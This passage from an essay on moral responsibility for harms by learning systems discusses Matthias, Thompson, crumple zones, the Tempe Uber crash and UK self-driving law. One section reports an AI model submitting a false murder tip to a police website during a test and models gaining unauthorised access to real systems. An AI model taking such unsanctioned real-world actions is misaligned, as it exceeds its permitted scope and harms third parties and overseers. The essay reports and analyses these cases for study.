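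On this account, a system has a control gap if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for a system of its type. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not. The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close such gaps, for example by adding safety barriers or restricting where it operates, as when regulators keep drones away from built-up areas.

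This approach has the advantage of applying before anyone gets hurt, unlike a theory that starts from blame for a death. The triage model had a control gap once its drift had raised the risk too far, perhaps months before the woman arrived. Someone could already have been failing in a duty then, and an inspector could have discovered the failure.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone. This argument works against defining a gap as a case where blame is fitting yet nobody can be blamed, but not against the weaker claim that someone *seems* to be responsible and nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, which is enough for the woman's family to want an answer.

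Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a better explanation of why someone seems to be responsible. People imagine a human in the machine's place. If a clerk carelessly gave someone a low score, the clerk would deserve blame, so when a program does it, somebody seems to deserve the same amount of blame. They think a young child is a better comparison, because a child can do harm without being blameworthy. This comparison removes the assumption that there is always a fixed amount of blame to assign, but it leaves open whether the adults in charge are to blame.

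Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, revised the proposal by splitting the old concept into epistemic responsibility gaps, which are difficulties in identifying who is to blame, and control misalignments, which are problems with how control is distributed. The division is useful because the two problems need different remedies, and the hospital could have both. If nobody recorded who switched on continued learning, investigators have an epistemic gap, and better records would help. If the developer controls the updates but only the hospital sees what happens to patients, control is misaligned, which better records would not fix.

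Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) summarises several of their views. Tigard thinks that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Köhler compares using an autonomous machine to using a trained dog, and treats the hard cases as accidents. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility.

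The comparison with dogs is helpful up to a point. An owner can be responsible for a bite without having foreseen it, because the owner should have trained the dog or kept it on a lead. But people have kept dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what they do, whereas nobody has comparable experience of a new model in its first month. Unless somebody has been testing and monitoring the model, it is too easy to call an early harm an accident. Whether there is a responsibility gap then depends partly on what people did beforehand, which philosophers can't settle in general.

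### Why a statistic can still set a duty

Matthias anticipated an appeal to statistics, such as a hypothetical finding that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He objects that this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to answer the question of responsibility. It is indeed no guarantee, and it doesn't establish who is responsible for the executive's half-hour wait, but people can use a statistic to determine when they have to act.

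Suppose the hospital belongs to a group that uses the model on 20,000 patients a month and, based on testing, expects it to miss 20 emergencies among them. Nobody can say which patients these will be, and the number will vary by chance. If the misses are independent of one another, the standard deviation, a measure of this variation, is about the square root of 20, or 4.5. Three standard deviations above 20 is about 33. If the model has not changed, the count will exceed 33 in only about one month in 370. The group can therefore give a safety manager the duty to investigate whenever the count exceeds 33. If it reaches 41 and the manager does nothing, the manager has broken that duty, even though nobody could have foreseen any of the 41 cases.

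Whoever sets that line also has to justify it. If the model deteriorated until it missed an average of 30 emergencies a month, the count would go above 33 in only about one month in four. The group would therefore wait about four months for the alarm, and by then the model would have missed about 40 more patients than expected. With a line at 28, just under two standard deviations above the expected count, the group would usually notice within two months, but it would also get a false alarm every two or three years. That seems acceptable when the misses can be fatal, so the duty should probably use the stricter line.

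The duty should also allow for other weaknesses in the calculation. Misses may not be independent, since a flu outbreak could cause many at once. The count would then vary more than the calculation assumes. A total can also hide a change in one group. If patients over 80 normally account for two of the 20 misses, misses in that group could triple while the total rose only to 24. The count must also come from information that the model does not distort. A manager who counted only recorded diagnoses could have seen the number of misses fall as the triage model drifted, because patients with low scores had fewer tests. Counting deaths and emergency returns to hospital would be safer.

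Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a low error rate doesn't make a wrong an accident. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for a wrong they commit. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that they never said a machine is acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do, since the standard for machines may be higher. This reply addresses how low the error rate must be, but it doesn't answer the objection that a low rate doesn't remove responsibility for a wrong.

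A better answer is that the employee chose to do wrong or was careless, which a good record doesn't change, while the model did neither. The people to judge are therefore those who released the model and looked after it, and its error rate is evidence about how well they did so. The objection does apply to them, since a safety manager who skipped the check in March can't excuse it by pointing to a low number of misses over the year.

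### Harm within the accepted rate

Suppose that everyone did their duty, the count for the month was 19, and the woman was one of the 19. No breach of duty explains her death, and Matthias is right that nobody may be to blame for it. But some people decided that a system with this rate of error was good enough to use. In a note on the cancer program, Matthias says that society decides to accept an inherently risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. The decision in the hospital's case was much narrower, because the developer chose how cautious the model should be and the hospital agreed to use it on its patients.

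Porter argues in a thesis that an unforeseen harm is still attributable to the people who decided to delegate the task to the machine, both those who designed and approved it and those who used it. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, or if their purpose did not morally justify exposing others to the risk. On this view, the hospital has to defend the figure of 20 as well as keep to it. The figure is easier to defend if nurses working without the model used to miss 35 emergencies a month than if they missed 15. The hospital should also be able to explain why it did not choose a more cautious setting, which would have missed fewer emergencies but made other patients wait longer.

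If the defence is good, nobody deserves blame, though someone may still owe the family an explanation. Counting the nurse among those who delegated seems too strict, because she did not decide to buy the model and could not realistically have refused to use it. The people who accepted the rate on the patients' behalf are better candidates.

### When surprise stops being an excuse

Harm of a new kind is harder to deal with because nobody knows what to count. Some duties still help, such as a hospital's duty to start using the system on one ward, keep the old procedure ready, and stop when it can't explain something that happens. These precautions reduce the damage from many kinds of surprises, but some harm may still occur, and the people involved can then fairly say that nobody could have expected it.

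Developers can plead that they could not foresee a system's conduct only while such systems are new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an early case in which a programmer released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, on the internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and got out of control. Friedman asked whether he had been negligent, given how little experience anyone had of such programs. Nobody would accept his excuse today, because everyone in computing knows what worms do. The excuse was doubtful even then, because he knew that the program would copy itself, even if he misjudged how fast, and so had reason to try it first on machines that he could disconnect.

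A recent incident at Anthropic shows how quickly the excuse that a system's conduct could not be foreseen can weaken. In a test on 18 July 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this incident among several kinds of unintended action, some on government websites. The company judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

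It was foreseeable that Claude would sooner or later fill in a form, because many web pages contain forms and it had been told to perform tasks on random pages, although nobody could have predicted that it would choose this murder case or this website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever writes such a list has to think of every harmful act beforehand. A limit on risk, such as testing only on copies of web pages, would have prevented the false tip without anyone having to think of it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

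The delay is harder to excuse than the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the test, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed by 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. From then on, Anthropic had good reason to check its other tests for effects on real websites, yet it took another 69 days to tell the police, who could not look for a false tip they didn't know about. Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents. That is a fair comparison of the harm, but the duties to monitor and report don't depend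 on how much harm results.

Reporting also changes what other people can be expected to know. Developers have a duty to keep up with known failures of systems like theirs, so once an incident is published, they have less excuse for being surprised by a similar one. The triage nurse has no such duty and could still be surprised. A developer that now lets a model act on live websites during a test can't claim that nobody could have expected it to submit a form.

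## Giving role-holders the knowledge and power their duties require

A hospital can give its safety manager the duty to investigate whenever the triage model misses more than 28 emergencies in a month. But the manager can't do what the role requires if nobody sends them the count, or if only the developer can switch the model off. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can", meaning that a duty binds only someone who can perform it. The objection to a role-based theory is that roles around learning systems often violate this principle. It is easy to write "the operator will intervene if the system fails" into a job description, but giving the operator the time, information and controls to intervene may be expensive or even impossible.

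People who make themselves unable to do their duty, such as drunk drivers, can still be to blame. Some duties are possible at any given moment, but hardly anyone could perform them for a whole shift. Watching a machine that almost never fails is one such duty, and it is common around learning systems because a human supervisor is the cheapest safeguard to add.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

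*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame for an accident although they had limited control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the front part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the system's reputation is protected at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the clogged pipe that started the trouble had been causing problems for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

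Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that they took more of the blame than their share of control justified. This is hard to measure, though it helps to ask whether another trained person in the same role would probably have done the same. If so, blaming the operator will not prevent the next accident, and investigators should look at whoever designed the role.

Elish also explains how rules can produce this result without anyone looking for a scapegoat. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, no certified part has malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame.

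Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and plaintiffs and the press blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. She infers that crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a well-publicised accident. That is plausible, but a few famous cases can't show how often it happens.

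In medicine, the risk is partly legal. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) comes from the York group that developed the role diagrams. The University of York defines a liability sink as a clinician who absorbs all the legal responsibility for a decision that AI influenced. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, think this is the likely outcome in England and Wales, where the structure of negligence law would probably leave clinicians solely negligent for harm that began with a software defect.

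Doctors may be at risk whichever way they decide. Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects health professionals, warns in a paper quoted by Mondaq that a clinician who rejects a sound recommendation could be accused of negligence, while one who follows a bad recommendation could become the liability sink. The triage nurse is in a similar position. If she overrules a low score and another patient suffers while waiting, she will have to explain why she ignored the model.

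### What happened in Tempe

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe in 2018, and the detailed record of the crash can be used to check these ideas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning fault, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour.

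| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, and the software placed her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.5 | Vehicle, unknown object, then bicycle | The predicted path switched between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
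| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded as the software prepared to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The safety driver turned the wheel |

The developers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a person's path only by tracking them consistently. It kept reclassifying Herzberg, so it could not track her consistently or predict her path.

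Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies, but the driver got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

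The driver's duty was to watch the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. If her duty had instead been to respond to alarms, she could not have performed it, because nobody can take over a car in the fifth of a second between the alarm and the impact. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation.

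The driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. According to Fox News, her lawyers claimed that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber's employees while the show played. If so, Uber's working practices would be partly to blame for her failure to watch the road.

Uber had removed several safeguards that could have made up for an inattentive driver. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second operator, who noted unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Uber also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with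 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's braking system on, the car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The 34% figure allows a rough estimate of how much a second operator could help. If a hazard appeared at a random moment, there was about a one in three chance that this driver was looking down. If a second operator had been just as inattentive, and the two had looked away independently, both would have been looking away about 12% of the time. The real share could be higher, because two bored people may lose attention together, or lower, because a colleague's presence makes it harder to watch television.

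The company had good reason to expect the problem. Supervisors rarely checked the driver-facing cameras in its cars, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Nobody's sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads, because the head of operations also did the safety manager's work.

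Arizona did not require a company that tested with a person in the car to apply for permission or show how it would keep that person alert. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's failings, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors charged only the driver, at first with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The prosecutor who cleared Uber came from another county because of a potential conflict of interest (WAMC, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the prosecutor's office did not explain its reasons.

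The driver deserved some of the blame. She chose to stream a show, which is different from losing concentration after an hour of watching an empty road, and she could have stopped at any time. But a few spot checks alone had caught 18 other operators using their phones, so another person in her seat might well have done the same. Uber could have made the job easier to do well. By the time it resumed testing nine months later, it had restored the second operator, kept Volvo's braking system on, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Her conviction may have been fair, but someone with the power to make those changes earlier should also have had to answer for not making them.

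### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

The Tempe case has the same structure as the scenarios in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, a 2020 experiment by Awad and colleagues. They asked people to divide the blame for a pedestrian's death between the primary driver of a car and a secondary driver who could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants put less blame on the machine. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation and that legislators should set the standards instead.

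By contrast, Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found that people blamed the automation and its creators more than the human when both had contributed equally to a crash. The public therefore does not always blame the nearest person. Both studies used hypothetical cases, and participants knew exactly what each driver had done wrong. After a real accident, the operator's error may be on video within days, while investigators can take months to find a design error. This delay would shift blame towards the operator even if people had no bias.

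### Revising the roles

A defender of role-based theory can reply that roles are not fixed. Zargar and Babaii, in *Responsibility Gap in AI*, point out that natural forces have always hurt people without anyone seeming responsible. Societies dealt with this by creating or changing roles so that someone had the knowledge and power to prevent the harm. For example, nobody is responsible for a flood in a valley without defences, but once a town has built a dyke and employed someone to inspect it, a flood may be that person's fault. Zargar and Babaii think the responsibility gap around AI calls for the same solution, with new tasks and new sources of knowledge and power.

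The dyke inspector in the comparison can do the job because the town built a wall and knows what a leak looks like. If the town had only appointed an inspector, it would have had somebody to blame for the next flood but no protection against it. So the objection still stands until whoever revises a role also provides the means to carry it out.

What the new role has to provide depends on what is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

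- A *culpability gap* is the gap that Matthias described, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can't explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from a program.
- A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works.
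- An *active responsibility gap* exists when people who design, manage or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to perform it.

A duty without the means to fulfill it belongs to the last of these, and it can lead to the others. If the hospital never tells its safety manager how many emergencies were missed, the manager has an excuse when a patient dies and nothing useful to tell the family.

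Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there is no culpability gap. Matthias assumed that responsibility requires full and direct control, but Khomkhunsorn holds that partial or indirect control is enough, and that harm is blameless if everyone took proper care. The remaining gaps are in accountability and active responsibility, partly because people who rely on automation stop seeing its results as their own. Tempe fits this account fairly well. Many people had some control, but too few of them treated the risk as their problem. Still, indirect control justifies blaming only the people who had it. Uber's managers did, since they decided how many operators sat in each car, but the triage nurse has hardly any influence over how the model learns.

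### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to close all four gaps by designing systems for *meaningful human control*, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. The version they use, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed in 2018, has two conditions that apply to the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations, not just to the software.

*Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. The machine need not understand any reasons, because the people in the arrangement can. Checking this condition starts with identifying everyone whose plans shape the system. In the Tempe case, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include Uber, because it wanted to develop its technology by testing unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona's authorities, because they wanted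 to attract technology companies. They think both deserve some blame, at least at first sight, and owe the public and Herzberg's relatives an explanation.

*Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use knows enough about what the system can and can't do. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for the system's behaviour, and be capable of living up to that role. The condition fails if managers have the technical ability to prevent accidents but not the motivation, while drivers have the motivation but not the skills.

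Tracking depends on which reasons count as relevant. In one sense the Tempe car responded well to its owner's reasons, since it avoided braking for false alarms, as Uber wanted. But it did not respond to a pedestrian's interest in crossing the road safely. To say that tracking failed, we must first decide that her interest mattered more than a smooth test drive. That decision is easy, but the hospital's decision about how cautious to make the triage model is harder, because a setting that protects one patient makes another wait.

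Tracing has a different weakness. A company could try to satisfy it by sending an engineer on a course about the system's limits and having them sign a statement accepting responsibility. If the engineer can't stop a test, they are better informed but still a crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to rule this out, since they count a fair capacity to avoid wrongdoing as part of the condition. But the condition rules it out only if "capacity" includes authority within the organisation as well as knowledge and skill.

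### New legal roles in the United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 attempts to revise roles by law. It creates an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company that takes general responsibility for ensuring that a vehicle continues to meet the legal standard for driving itself. A *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving. While the vehicle drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees it.

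Unlike Uber's safety driver, a user-in-charge does not have to watch the road. The vehicle may signal the user to take over, but it must allow enough time and deal safely with the situation if the user doesn't respond. The user becomes answerable for the driving only after taking control or once that time has run out. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information, which regulators need in order to supervise them.

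This matches duties to abilities much better than the arrangements in Tempe did. However, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. A prototype like Uber's, with a safety driver ready to brake, would not qualify, so that person would still be legally responsible as its driver. The new roles therefore protect people in finished vehicles more than people testing unfinished ones.

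It is also too early to judge how the roles work in practice. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of the scheme depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

### Supervision that nobody can do well

Some machines act too fast for anyone to supervise, so people need to exercise control earlier, through limits and automatic safeguards such as Volvo's braking system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a self-driving car in a dedicated lane, with signs it can read and few surprises, could be under meaningful human control without a human supervising it. The people who chose the lane and tested the car would then have to meet the tracing condition.

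Extra time doesn't help when a system is too opaque. Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's cases, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, more than four minutes after ice blocked its speed sensors, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disengaged, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The pilots had the time and the controls they needed, but the warnings made lowering the nose seem wrong when it was the correct action.

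Giving supervisors more information can make their oversight worse. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research suggesting that detailed explanations can tire people until they accept whatever the system recommends. Supervising several AI agents is harder still, because one agent's mistake becomes another's input, making it hard to tell where an error began. A triage nurse with forty patients waiting would probably get more from a plain warning that the model is unreliable for people over 80 than from a page of reasons for each score.

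Dull supervision is the hardest case because the problem grows as the machine improves. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails, and concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. A more accurate triage model could therefore make the nurse a less reliable check on it. Uber's chime helps keep a driver's eyes on the road, but it can't detect whether the driver is thinking about what is there. The hospital might do better to give the nurse an active task, such as ranking one patient in ten before she sees the model's score. That would keep her in practice and give the safety manager independent rankings to compare with the model's.

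Despite these limits, one can still reply that roles can be revised, but adding a person is not enough to establish human control. Zargar and Babaii themselves doubt that having someone approve or veto a system's actions gives real control, because people tend to trust the system too much. If no supervisor could do the job well, the duty should go to the people who set the system's limits. If they can't make the system safe enough without a supervisor, they have a duty not to deploy it.

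### Four questions for any assigned duty

Before giving someone a duty, an organisation can ask four questions about them:

1. **Can they see the problem?** The information must reach them in time to act, and the system must not distort it.
2. **Can they understand it?** They need not know how the model works inside, but they must be able to tell a fault from normal behaviour.
3. **Can they stop it?** They need a control that works and the authority to use it, even when stopping is inconvenient for their managers.
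4. **Can they refuse the role?** They must be able to decline the duty or hand it back without losing their job. After the Tempe crash, Uber took a step in this direction by letting any employee in its self-driving division report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the organisation should supply what is missing or give the duty to someone who has it. The fourth question matters because the person in the role is often the first to notice that something is missing. A safety manager who never receives the count of missed emergencies has an excuse for not investigating them, but not for keeping quiet about the missing count for a year, unless they would have lost their job for speaking up.

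The hospital might give the triage nurse the duty to look again at a patient who seems sicker than the score suggests, and she can do that if she has time. She can't catch drift in the model, because she sees one score at a time, doesn't know what happens to most patients afterwards, and can move someone up the queue but can't switch off the learning. The hospital should give the duty to catch drift to the safety manager, and it has to provide the count, someone who can interpret it, and the authority to go back to the last tested version.

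## The problem of many hands

Even if everyone around the triage model has a duty they can perform, it may be impossible to say who is responsible for a death, because so many people contributed to it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands and described it in government, where many officials contribute to each decision in many ways. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, adds that writers on political ethics tend to imagine one official who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone. Focusing on the nurse at the triage desk when discussing AI is a similar mistake.

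### Rank and group

One common solution is to hold the most senior person responsible. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1980 article, lists several objections to this. Formal chains of authority don't accurately describe how politics works, and superiors don't fully control their subordinates. Politicians are also suspiciously quick to accept "full responsibility" for a subordinate's failure. Doing so ends the inquiry and does them little harm, since the public doesn't really believe they were at fault. The hospital's chief executive could similarly apologise to the woman's family, and nobody would find out who had switched on continued learning.

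This objection applies directly to role-based theories, because rank is a kind of role. It succeeds against any theory on which the person at the top is responsible for everything their subordinates do. But under a role-based theory, the chief executive can instead have specific duties, such as appointing a competent safety manager and reading that manager's reports, and be judged by how well she fulfills them.

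The other common solution is to hold the group responsible, either by blaming every member equally or by blaming only the organisation. This ignores differences in individual blame. An engineer who protested against continued learning would be as much to blame as the manager who overruled her. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts fining an organisation but objects to stopping there, because individual members still suffer many of the consequences and individual officials still have to put things right.

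### Personal responsibility and its excuses

Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it (the causal criterion) and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion). In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) explains how to apply these criteria in large organisations. Someone normally counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without them. They also count if the outcome would have depended on their act had nobody else's act been enough to produce it. Otherwise, two people who each did enough to cause a disaster could both escape responsibility by arguing that the other would have caused it anyway.

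A person must be a cause of a harm to be responsible for it, but nearly everyone in the hospital meets that condition. He therefore picks out the causes that matter partly by looking at what people should have done. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but may still be one of its most important causes if the executive neglected a duty. Personal responsibility is thus less at odds with role-based theory than it first appears, because picking out the important causes depends partly on people's duties, many of which come from their roles.

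The disagreement is sharper over the excuses that people in organisations give:

- *"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have."* This is often true in an organisation, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each possible replacement in turn, and nobody is responsible.
- *"It wasn't my job."* Wikisum reports that this can be a good excuse for someone whose post was far removed from the decision, but that an adviser who only made a suggestion is not automatically excused. That depends on how much influence the adviser had.
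- *"I didn't know."* This fails if the person avoided finding out or was negligent. An executive need not have foreseen which crew would skip which procedure, only that crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to skip some.
- *"I had no choice."* Officials usually mean that they disliked all their options. The question then is which options they really had. Regulators who had to allow risky deep-water drilling could still have demanded more spending on safety.

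A role-based theory is most likely to go wrong in judging the excuse "It wasn't my job". Suppose a consultant with no formal authority persuaded the hospital to switch on continued learning. A list of roles might omit the consultant, yet the advice may have mattered more than the manager's approval. Defenders of the theory can reply that giving expert advice is a role with its own duty of care, but the theory needs to take account of what people did as well as their job titles.

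Investigators can often use these criteria to find somebody responsible. Thompson concedes, however, that even after they have given everyone their share of blame, the harm can be far greater than all the individual faults put together. In later work he therefore proposed appointing people to oversee the design of organisations.

### Three versions of the problem

People use "many hands" for at least three situations, which need different remedies.

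In some cases a person is responsible, but outsiders can't find out who. This is Veluwenkamp's epistemic responsibility gap, which calls for better records.

In other cases, investigators know exactly who did what, and still nobody is individually responsible. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues define the problem this way in their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they mean a situation in which the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals can. *The Problem of Many Hands*, a teaching page from TU Delft, describes a hypothetical new fire-resistant material that turns out to cause cancer in some conditions. One person studied its atomic properties, another designed firefighters' clothing with it, the director of the fire brigade hired the designer, and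 a fourth person cleaned the clothes. Complete records of what these four did would not necessarily show that any of them was at fault.

Finally, the duties may never have been assigned. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish five senses of moral responsibility, among them blameworthiness and the obligation to see to it that something happens, and describe a version of the problem for each. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, following van de Poel and Zwart, makes a simpler distinction between a backward-looking problem, after something has gone wrong, and a forward-looking one, when people need to act together to achieve something. The hospital had a forward-looking problem as long as nobody had the job of comparing scores with later diagnoses, even before anyone died.

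The book's definition is weak for supply chains because it assumes that there is a collective to hold responsible. The data supplier, developer, integrator and hospital are linked by contracts but have no common management. Van de Poel and colleagues partly address this by recognising "occasional collections", groups without a common aim whose members could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent harm. The companies around the triage model might qualify, but only if at least one of them could have seen that they needed to organise.

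### From the Therac-25 to machine learning

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shows how a disaster can come from several decisions that each looked harmless. Between 1985 and 1987, its overdoses injured at least six patients, several of whom died. An earlier model had some of the same software errors, but separate hardware locks prevented overdoses. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer reused software from its earlier machines and left out the locks, relying on the software instead. In Texas, an operator quickly corrected a typing mistake, and the software failed to set the machine up properly for the corrected instructions. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which gave the operator almost no information. The machine often stopped with messages like this, so operators were used to pressing a key to continue.

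The programming error had hurt nobody while the locks were there, and leaving out the locks would have hurt nobody if the software had been sound, so everyone involved could say their own part was safe. But under Thompson's criteria, some of them are still responsible. Whoever decided to do without the locks had a choice, and should have known that the software had never had to prevent an overdose on its own. The operator has a much better excuse, because the manufacturer had made the warning meaningless.

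In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. The first is the problem of many hands. The others are the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable, the temptation to blame the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits these barriers for machine learning.

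She found many hands at several levels. Within a company, no one person is responsible for every decision about the software. Different teams write different parts, often using code from outside, and the finished program depends on other programs. It may also control a physical machine, and then it can be hard to tell whether a fault lay in the code, the hardware or the connection between them. The Therac-25 had this problem, since neither its software errors nor its lack of hardware interlocks would have caused the overdoses alone.

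Machine learning adds more people at every level. Cooper and colleagues describe how a model is developed. Some people define the task and choose the data, others choose the type of model and train it many times with different settings, and others pick the version that scores best on some measure. If no version is good enough, the team goes back and changes an earlier decision. Another group monitors the model after release. A bias in the data can grow when someone later chooses a model by its average accuracy, so the person who chose the data and the person who chose the model may both contribute to the same error.

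Developers also start from models that other companies have trained, and each of these models is the work of many hands. The company that trained the model designed it for general use, while the hospital needs it for one particular job. If the model fails at that job, the company that trained it may be partly to blame for not saying clearly enough what it was suitable for.

Blaming bugs is a stronger excuse in machine learning than it was in ordinary software, because people expect a statistical model to make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that, based on testing, is expected to be right 94% of the time. If it performs as expected, the developers can say that each mistake was one of the expected 6%. If it does much worse, they may call that a bug too, even if the cause was negligence or a change in the patients. A count like the safety manager's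 would help to tell these explanations apart.

Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms back to a reused model as a technical challenge that people can meet. That is encouraging where the difficulty is finding out who did what, but tracing helps the woman's family much less if it leads to many people who all did their jobs properly.

### When everyone complies

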